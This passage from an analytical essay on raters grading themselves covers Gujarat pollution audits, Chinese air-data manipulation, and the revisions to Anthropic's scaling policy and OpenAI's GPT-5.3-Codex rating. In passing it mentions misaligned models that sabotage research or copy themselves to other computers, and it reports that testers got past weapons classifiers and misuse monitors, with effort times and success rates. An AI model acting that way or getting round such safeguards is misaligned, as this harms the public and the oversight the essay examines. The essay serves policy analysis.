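The rechecks also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to please a client would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Some auditors probably skipped the measurements to save money and wrote down a number that would pass without attracting attention.

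Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges were, so a plant could have run its filters for the audit and switched them off afterwards, making an honest reading look false. But plants under the new rules also knew their audit dates and had more reason to prepare, yet the gap between their auditors' readings and the colleges' was small.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. In the same firm's reports, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit at plants under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

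### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including those that had submitted no audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL, the research network that ran the fieldwork, puts the overall fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

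However, the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which could improve a great deal and still break the law. The limit for one standard measure of organic waste in water is 30 milligrams per litre, and plants without further treatment of their wastewater averaged 191. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would bring that average down to about 130, still more than four times the limit.

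The dirtiest plants also had the most to fear from an accurate report. Closure warnings and disconnections made up less than 10% of the Board's responses when its own inspectors found pollution below 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% when they found it above ten times the limit.

The pollution result is less secure than the result on false reports. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the estimated effect, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The effect also becomes smaller and statistically insignificant if the comparison includes only plants that submitted audits. Duflo and colleagues suggest this is because the worst polluters under the old rules tended not to submit audits.

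### Which change mattered

In the decision model, C was large under the old rules because an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client, and L was small because the Board rarely checked. Random assignment and central payment removed most of C, while the rechecks and the accuracy bonus raised L. Every plant in the new scheme got all of these changes, because there were too few plants to test them separately, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

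The bonus began a year after the new rules, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. Plants under the old rules had no such jump. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else could have changed that January. Some of the improvement happened without the bonus, since auditors under the new rules were already reporting higher pollution in the first year.

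The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the change in the audits. It was 21,000 rupees above the old average, but the extra travel, sampling and laboratory work cost an estimated 26,000 rupees. Without rechecks, an auditor could have made more money by taking the higher fee and still not measuring pollution.

The parts of the reform probably also depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors business, despite the rechecks. If the researchers had assigned auditors but nobody had rechecked the audits, a plant could have paid its auditor privately for a good report.

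### What the experiment needed and what followed

The researchers could recheck an auditor because pollution is a physical quantity that two people can measure with the same equipment. A judgement, such as an outside reviewer's opinion of an AI developer's safeguards, would be harder to recheck. The second measurement and the auditors' fees also required money, which came from research funds. Duflo and colleagues estimated the total cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

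The Board could punish plants, and without that power accurate readings would have achieved little. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. The lawsuit over the audits also made the Board willing to try something new. Nicholas Ryan, one of the researchers, told Pande and Datla that such an ambitious project might not have been possible if the subject hadn't already been an urgent problem for the Board.

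The Board adopted a reformed scheme in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed amount. J-PAL's description of the statewide scheme doesn't mention rechecks or accuracy bonuses. The state of Odisha exempts some moderately polluting plants from routine inspections if they submit an audit. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) picks the auditor at random and pays the auditor itself, and the plants pay a set fee.

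There is less evidence on how well Gujarat's permanent scheme works. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined 26 audit reports from 2017–18 and 2018–19. CAG's *Other important issues* (2022) describes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and those from the Board's inspections and continuous monitors. It doesn't state whether the auditors' readings were higher or lower, so the mismatches may be errors rather than under-reporting. CAG also found that the Board was short of staff. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of industrial permits it oversaw more than tripled, but the number of samples it took each year rose by a quarter.

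National rules adopt only part of the Gujarat design. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment of auditors but leaves the payment of audit fees to later guidelines. Another clause lets auditors take on work "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the business that needs the audit. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules ban financial ties between auditors and the businesses they audit but don't address the conflict of interest that payment itself can create. In March 2026 the government chose an agency to certify auditors, according to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. In late May the agency was still preparing its application forms.

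### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

In China, city governments used to measure their own air pollution, and the results affected their officials' careers. From 2000, major cities had to publish a daily air pollution index, and a day at or below 100 counted as a "blue-sky day". From 2006 to 2010, air quality was worth up to 20 points in a city's annual environmental assessment. If *p* was the share of blue-sky days, a city with automatic monitors scored

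20 × (*p* − 30%) / 55%,

up to the full 20 points at 85%. Each extra blue-sky day was therefore worth about a tenth of a point, whether the index had been 99 or 40. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* adds that a city also needed at least 80% blue-sky days, and from 2007 at least 85%, to qualify for a national environmental award.

In Chengdu in 2007, 52 days were just under the cutoff for a blue-sky day and none were just over it, according to TIME's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested for this pattern in daily readings from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. A city can get more blue-sky days honestly by closing factories or restricting traffic, and this may cause readings to bunch below the cutoff. But weather also affects pollution, so nobody can control the exact level, and the number of honest readings should not drop sharply just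 above the cutoff.

About half of the cities had such a break in their readings for coarse particles, the pollutant that most often kept a day from counting as a blue-sky day. Readings for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which seldom affected the count, had no such break. Ghanem and Zhang also compared pairs of similar cities and found that suspicious reports were more likely on days with little wind and good visibility. Pollution tends to build up when there is little wind, and people are less likely to doubt a low figure when the air looks clear. Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive because they had no second set of measurements. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) later estimated that officials in Beijing had manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of the blue-sky days they reported each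 year.

In 2012 China's central government announced a system of automatic monitors that would send readings directly to Beijing and the public. Cities joined on different dates, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares readings just before and just after each switch. Reported coarse-particle pollution rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Actual pollution is unlikely to have jumped in so many places on the day the monitors changed. An earlier version of the paper found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air.

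Moving borderline days under the cutoff would have changed the average by much less than 35%, so the old readings were probably too low on many other days. A test for bunching would not detect most of those low readings. Some of the increase may have come from better measurement rather than an end to tampering, because continuous monitors also record hours when nobody would have taken a sample. The low readings did harm in either case. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch, which suggests people had been protecting themselves too little.

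Automatic monitors make it harder to falsify a reading, but officials can still arrange for cleaner air on the days that matter most. The news site BIV described a study of 189 Chinese cities from December 2013 to March 2016. The air quality index was about 4.8% below its seasonal average during each city's annual political meetings, which last about five days, and 8.2% above it in the five days after.

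## Anthropic's capability thresholds from 2023 to 2026

The dangerous abilities of an AI model are harder to measure than the emissions from a chimney in Gujarat, where a second engineer could repeat the measurement and show that an auditor was wrong. The company that built the model also usually does the measuring. Anthropic tests each of its new Claude models and decides which capability thresholds the model has reached. Like a bank that estimates its own risk, it also bears the cost of a high rating, because it pays for the safeguards that follow.

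Developers call these tests evaluations. Some are quick, such as sets of questions about biology, and others take months, such as laboratory trials of whether novices do better with a model's help. The developer compares the results with the capability thresholds in its safety framework. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, including OpenAI, which has its own set of levels.

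### Safety levels and an implied pause

The first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about such models.

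If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the policy implied that Anthropic would stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. However, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version extended this exception to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund point out that this clause was in a footnote.

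Anthropic also revised the thresholds early on. In the first version, a model able to copy itself and survive without human help would have needed ASL-3. Version 2.0, in October 2024, turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company made the change because it no longer thought that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3.

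Version 2.0 replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was well short of each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company, as the draft shutdown order had at Davis-Besse. Anthropic also doubled the time allowed between full assessments to six months. According to its version log (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted that some earlier evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. These omissions make a model look less capable than it is, although Anthropic thought the results were unlikely to be far off.

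### The level 3 safeguards of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about which attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time.

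Anthropic's argument for the change was reasonable. The main danger at this level was that many people would get help with biological or chemical weapons, and a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. But the argument had been just as good a year earlier, and Anthropic made it only shortly before it would have had to meet the standard.

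Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie paper on conditional promises, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls that some colleagues thought ASL-3 meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others had a lower standard in mind. He considered the first aim unrealistic in the time available. He thought Anthropic probably met the second even without one of the main measures it had built, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The amendment redefined the standard as the version Anthropic could meet, and although the argument for this was good, the timing was suspicious.

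Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4 cautiously. It applied ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, although it had not shown that the model could help a novice build a weapon. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic treated doubt as a reason to add protection, whereas in the second vote at Davis-Besse it had been a reason to keep the reactor running.

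Anthropic later wrote that it had been able to introduce ASL-3 protections unilaterally and that the burden on its operations had been reasonable.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the research threshold

Anthropic's other main concern was AI that speeds up AI research, because progress might then become too fast for anyone to test the results. In March 2025, version 2.1 divided the threshold for this ability into two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It would reach the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capability.

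If a model reached the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the risks from a model that pursues its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold. But the company wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

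Anthropic handled similar doubts about the two thresholds differently. It couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the biological threshold, so it applied the safeguards for one that had. When it could barely rule out that a model had crossed the research threshold, it decided that the model had not, but still did much of the work that crossing it would have required.

This is weak evidence that the burden of the required duties influenced the rating. Anthropic had largely met the AI R&D-4 requirements by writing the sabotage report, so it had little to gain from a lower rating. The burdensome requirements were those for AI R&D-5, and nobody was suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that threshold.

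### What version 3.0 removed

Two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, and it dropped AI R&D-4. Anthropic kept revising the research threshold that remained:

| Version | Research threshold | What reaching it required of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025), lower | Automate the work of an entry-level researcher | An affirmative case about misaligned models |
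| 2.1 (March 2025), upper | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | Much stronger safeguards, or a pause |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Work on published safety goals |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Double the pace at which models improve, not just researchers' productivity | The same |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Replace all research staff at competitive cost, or double the pace, probably through automation and with further acceleration likely | The same |

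The policy now has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stronger safeguards, such as security that could withstand most state-backed hackers, moved to the industry column. Anthropic reasoned that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections already in place.

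Two new documents replaced the old duties. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic intends to reach but does not treat as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes how dangerous the company's models are, including some it uses only internally.

Doubling the pace of progress, as the research threshold requires, is more demanding than it sounds. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, together they improve ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Under version 3.4, the pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

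The July revision also excluded a case that had come up in discussion. Suppose AI tools kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its former speed. AI would have doubled the pace relative to a world without it, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. The company explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of runaway improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". The revision took effect on 8 July 2026, one week before the date of Anthropic's next assessment of its models. It probably didn't decide the result, since the pace that summer was rising rather than steady. Still, outsiders have reason to look closely when a rater changes a threshold it is approaching.

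### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had been pushing for it since February 2025. In his post, which presents his own views and not the company's, he says more clearly than any other rater in these cases that a costly duty was distorting the ratings.

Karnofsky was worried about two thresholds, AI R&D-5 and CBRN-4 (the higher of two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). Staff generally understood that reaching either would oblige Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that security by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

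Saying that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company", with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track. He said he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

In the decision model, this is a rater whose C exceeds L, so no test result can justify declaring a threshold crossed. A pause of several years could cost an AI company its position in the industry, while most of the harm from a missed threshold would fall on other people. The ASL-3 duties cost less, and Anthropic accepted them without being sure that the threshold had been crossed. The contrast fits the theory that pressure grows with the cost of the duty, but it compares one threshold that Anthropic treated as crossed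 with two that it may never have reached under the old policy.

Karnofsky's testimony is good evidence that Anthropic was under pressure to under-rate its models, but no evidence that it did so. Employees seldom volunteer that their company had a strong motive to misjudge its own products, and his admission invites suspicion of every earlier rating. But he identifies no rating that changed and no document that shows the pressure, as the June 2014 memo did at WHO. He was also arguing for a change that he had led, and distorted ratings were one of his reasons for it.

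He argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good because its rivals would carry on. He also expects developers to spend a long time in a "grey zone" where they cannot show that a model is safe but cannot convince others that it is dangerous. A company that paused there would look as if it were crying wolf.

Karnofsky also expects people to write risk reports more honestly when they have not set themselves excessive penalties for reaching certain conclusions. Under the old policy, each report had to conclude either that the models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards were good enough, because any other conclusion meant a pause. A Risk Report only has to describe the risk, "whatever it is". He could be right about honesty even if he is wrong about the pause, because a duty worth having can still distort the rating that triggers it.

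### The case for a binding duty

Many readers had thought the penalty was the purpose of the policy. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. The commenter compared the revision to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. The commenter argued that a promise the company can withdraw when it becomes inconvenient was never a commitment.

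Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom the commenter had quoted, replied that he had only been explaining what the policy said at the time, and that it did state when Anthropic would pause. He added that he had always expected such policies to work by becoming regulation, and that this now seemed extremely unlikely.

Karnofsky says in his defence that he wanted the policies to push companies into building safeguards, give regulators something to copy and create agreement about the risks, and that a pause was never a core goal. His earlier writing mentions escape clauses, and several commenters accepted that he had been consistent. The complaint is stronger against Anthropic, because its own documents used the words "public commitment".

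The same commenter had long argued that no AI company could secure its weights against a state without drastic measures, and had heard in reply that Anthropic was committed to doing so. The commenter believes that some people working on AI safety outside the company based their strategies on that promise. If so, an unachievable duty did harm before it came into force, because it made a future danger seem already dealt with.

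Williams and Freund changed their minds about the update while writing their review. They disliked it at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking that commitment would have attracted public scrutiny, and keeping it would have credibly signaled danger. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect.

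Williams and Freund came to view Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment more favourably after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which they had never thought likely. It could also have used the escape clause, but this would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. Dropping the commitment openly seemed to them better than either. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

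### Ratings after the pause was gone

If Karnofsky is right about honesty, Anthropic's ratings should have become more candid after February 2026, but the first Risk Report was not a good start. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a non-profit evaluator that had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR published two versions of the review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

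Anthropic disclosed more in some respects in its second report, in August. It raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. One of the increases followed the disclosure that the classifiers, the automatic filters that block help with weapons, had had a gap for eleven months without Anthropic noticing.

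The two reports are hard to compare because the thresholds changed between them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated definitions for both research automation and novel weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained that Anthropic several times conceded versions of his objections in its August report but left its conclusions unchanged. This is easier to do when a report has no duties attached, because a concession doesn't require any action.

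In the August report, Anthropic was least candid about the research threshold. The public version said that AI had sped up Anthropic's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this version with a private one that Anthropic gave METR. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

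METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

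An estimate of 1.97 is just under the threshold of 2, much as a Las Vegas restaurant with ten demerits just qualifies for an A, but a single figure can't show bunching. The difference in wording is better evidence, because Anthropic's own analysis put the result in the grey zone while its public statement put it below the threshold. Fear of a pause can't explain this difference, because Anthropic had removed the pause requirement six months earlier. Commercial secrecy can explain why Anthropic withheld the figures, but it is a weaker explanation for why the public statement left out the doubt.

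Crossing the threshold still brings some burdens. If a model crosses it and the Risk Report contains important redactions, Anthropic must give outside reviewers an essentially complete version and let them publish their opinion. News of the crossing would also attract attention from regulators, rivals and the press.

### The November determination

METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. They roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had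 found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic agreed, in a document for investors. The company was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how it changed one paragraph of its prospectus:

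| Filing in 2026 | Anthropic's position on the research threshold |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. The policy allows it to count an expected doubling. This helps prevent a late determination, since benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it. But it makes the determination hard to check, because Anthropic redacted its forecasts.

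This was the kind of declaration that Karnofsky thought the old policy discouraged. Under version 2.2 it would probably have meant a pause, and under version 3.4 it did not. That supports his argument, but there are at least two other explanations for the declaration. METR had just published a similar conclusion, so denying it would have been awkward. Investors can also sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, which gives the company a strong reason to err on the side of disclosure. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. If removing the pause had been enough to make the company candid, it would probably have told the public as well as its investors.

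The determination also left every existing model with its old rating. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (a report on the model's tests and risks), Anthropic had written that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two positions are compatible because the determination was about future models. But the remaining duties apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold, so it isn't obvious that the determination brings those duties into force. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

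One of those duties is to delay development and release as needed if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It has a similar duty if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic can't match them. Because the delay now depends on a judgement about competitors, the pressure on hazard ratings may shift to that judgement, since a company that doesn't want to pause has a reason to find the evidence of its own lead unclear.

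### The two biological weapons thresholds

Anthropic also made the duties attached to its higher biological threshold much lighter. The lower threshold, formerly CBRN-3, concerns people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, and weapons that already exist. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

In 2025 a model reached the higher threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Since May 2026, it has had to be able to help a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists, whom the team would otherwise need. Anthropic changed the wording "to better track the threat model of concern". The new definition is more precise, but it isn't clear whether it is easier or harder to meet, since the type of team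 and the type of help both changed.

If a model reaches the higher threshold, Anthropic now plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. It only recommends security against well-resourced attackers for the industry.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that the tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

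The November judgement is easier to believe than it would have been a year earlier, because a different answer would not have required a pause. It still depends on evidence that is hard to get. Anthropic explained in February that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which shows that the risk may not be low but not that it is high. Slower tests are more informative, but their results go out of date. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI help made no significant difference to whether 153 novices in a real laboratory completed a core set of tasks. By the time the results appeared, the models the novices had used were more than six months old.

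### What the pause was worth

Whether the public lost much safety depends on how likely Anthropic was to declare a threshold crossed under the old policy, and how likely anyone is to act on a declaration under the new one. Some invented numbers illustrate this for a model that has crossed a threshold. If admitting the crossing obliges the company to pause, it might admit it one time in five and always pause, so a pause would follow 20% of the time. Without that duty, it might admit the crossing four times in five, but a pause would follow only if a government imposed one. If governments did so after one admission in ten, there would be a pause 8% of the time. At these admission rates, removing the duty would lead to more pauses only if governments imposed them after more than a quarter of admissions.

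Karnofsky would object that these pauses are not equally valuable, since a government could stop every company at once. If a pause by every company is worth five times as much as a pause by one, the new arrangement is better as long as governments act on more than one in twenty admissions.

He thinks a solitary pause is pointless partly because there is so little political interest in slowing AI down. This is a difficulty for his case, because an honest rating also achieves less when governments care less. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that government action on AI safety had been slow and that its own uncertain results made a weak case for more action. Candid reports may still help raise political interest over time, which a report written to avoid a pause would not.

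The threat of a pause brought real but limited protection at ASL-3. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become as hard to jailbreak for weapons purposes without the policy, because the work needed busy people from many parts of the company. A commenter guessed that about ten hours' effort would still break any model. A researcher who had tested the biological filters replied that finding a general way around them had taken more like 40 hours, and that Anthropic had then fixed the flaw. The policy also didn't ensure that the protection worked. The eleven-month gap in the classifiers came to light in August 2026, so it must have begun by September 2025, when the old policy was still in force.

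Softer goals can also produce results. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Its deadline was January 2027, and it finished on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). But Anthropic chose a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and it judged the result itself. Karnofsky thinks ambitious but achievable targets motivate people best. Such targets are less useful when safety requires something the company can't achieve on schedule, which is when a pause would matter most.

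The plans for the research threshold now include recording all critical development work, using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and exploring new kinds of security. They do not include an unconditional delay. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that when news of the November determination spread, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, condemned Anthropic for pursuing AI that can build itself.

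Separating the rating from the duty worked better at Fukushima, because Japan's government could order evacuations without waiting for the INES level. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve each Risk Report and also decide whether development and release go ahead. The board and a separate trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous too.

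## GPT-5.3-Codex and a law that enforces a company's own safety levels

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, a California law already required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It still lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became an early test of the law that same month. OpenAI gave the model a high hazard rating, then argued that one of the duties attached to that rating didn't apply.

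### What SB 53 enforces

The law covers any developer that trains a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside assessors and how they manage the risks of models they use internally. The law addresses catastrophes, such as a single incident in which a model helps someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people.

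A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law also bars a developer from making materially misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

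SB 53 lets a company set its own thresholds, choose the safeguards for each level and rate its own models, then binds it to do what it promised for each rating. The company can avoid a burdensome duty by giving a model a lower rating or by promising less in the first place. A developer with specific commitments runs a greater legal risk than one with vague commitments. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that companies' frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits.

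The fine is also small compared with the cost of some duties. If waiting for safeguards would cost a company $20 million in lost sales, it would save $19 million by not waiting, even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation. The law doesn't specify whether a breach lasting several weeks counts as one violation or many. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz wrote that he wouldn't delay such a release by even a day to avoid the fine. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent, since it is easier to explain that a company broke the law than that it misread its own policy.

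### OpenAI's High level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important security flaws.

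A group of OpenAI employees, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends a rating and safeguards. The company's leaders appoint the group's members, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. This leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that the framework doesn't commit the company to any particular protection. But the framework's cybersecurity section lists what a High rating requires, including secure storage of the model, safeguards against misuse by customers and, for large-scale use inside OpenAI, safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to another computer.

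OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the company's warning levels on all three of its hacking tests. In the most realistic test, it succeeded at 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

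There was also evidence against a High rating. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model solved none of the challenges in a harder set of attack scenarios run by the security company Irregular. OpenAI considered good results on its own tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It applied the rating anyway because it could not rule out that the model had the ability, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, who criticised much else about the release, praised this decision.

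The rating required safeguards against misuse, which OpenAI had spent months building. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically and required some frequent users of the model's hacking abilities to prove their identity. The company also judged for itself whether these safeguards were good enough. Testers had found six ways to get past the main monitor on every harmful request they tried, and OpenAI decided they did not justify a delay. The UK government's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a single message that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests within 200 attempts at each.

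### The disputed duty

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had released the model without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only if a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack through a long series of steps without human direction. The system card called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. These are the main passages:

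| Passage | Content | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Framework: duties for High cybersecurity | Safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | Midas Project |
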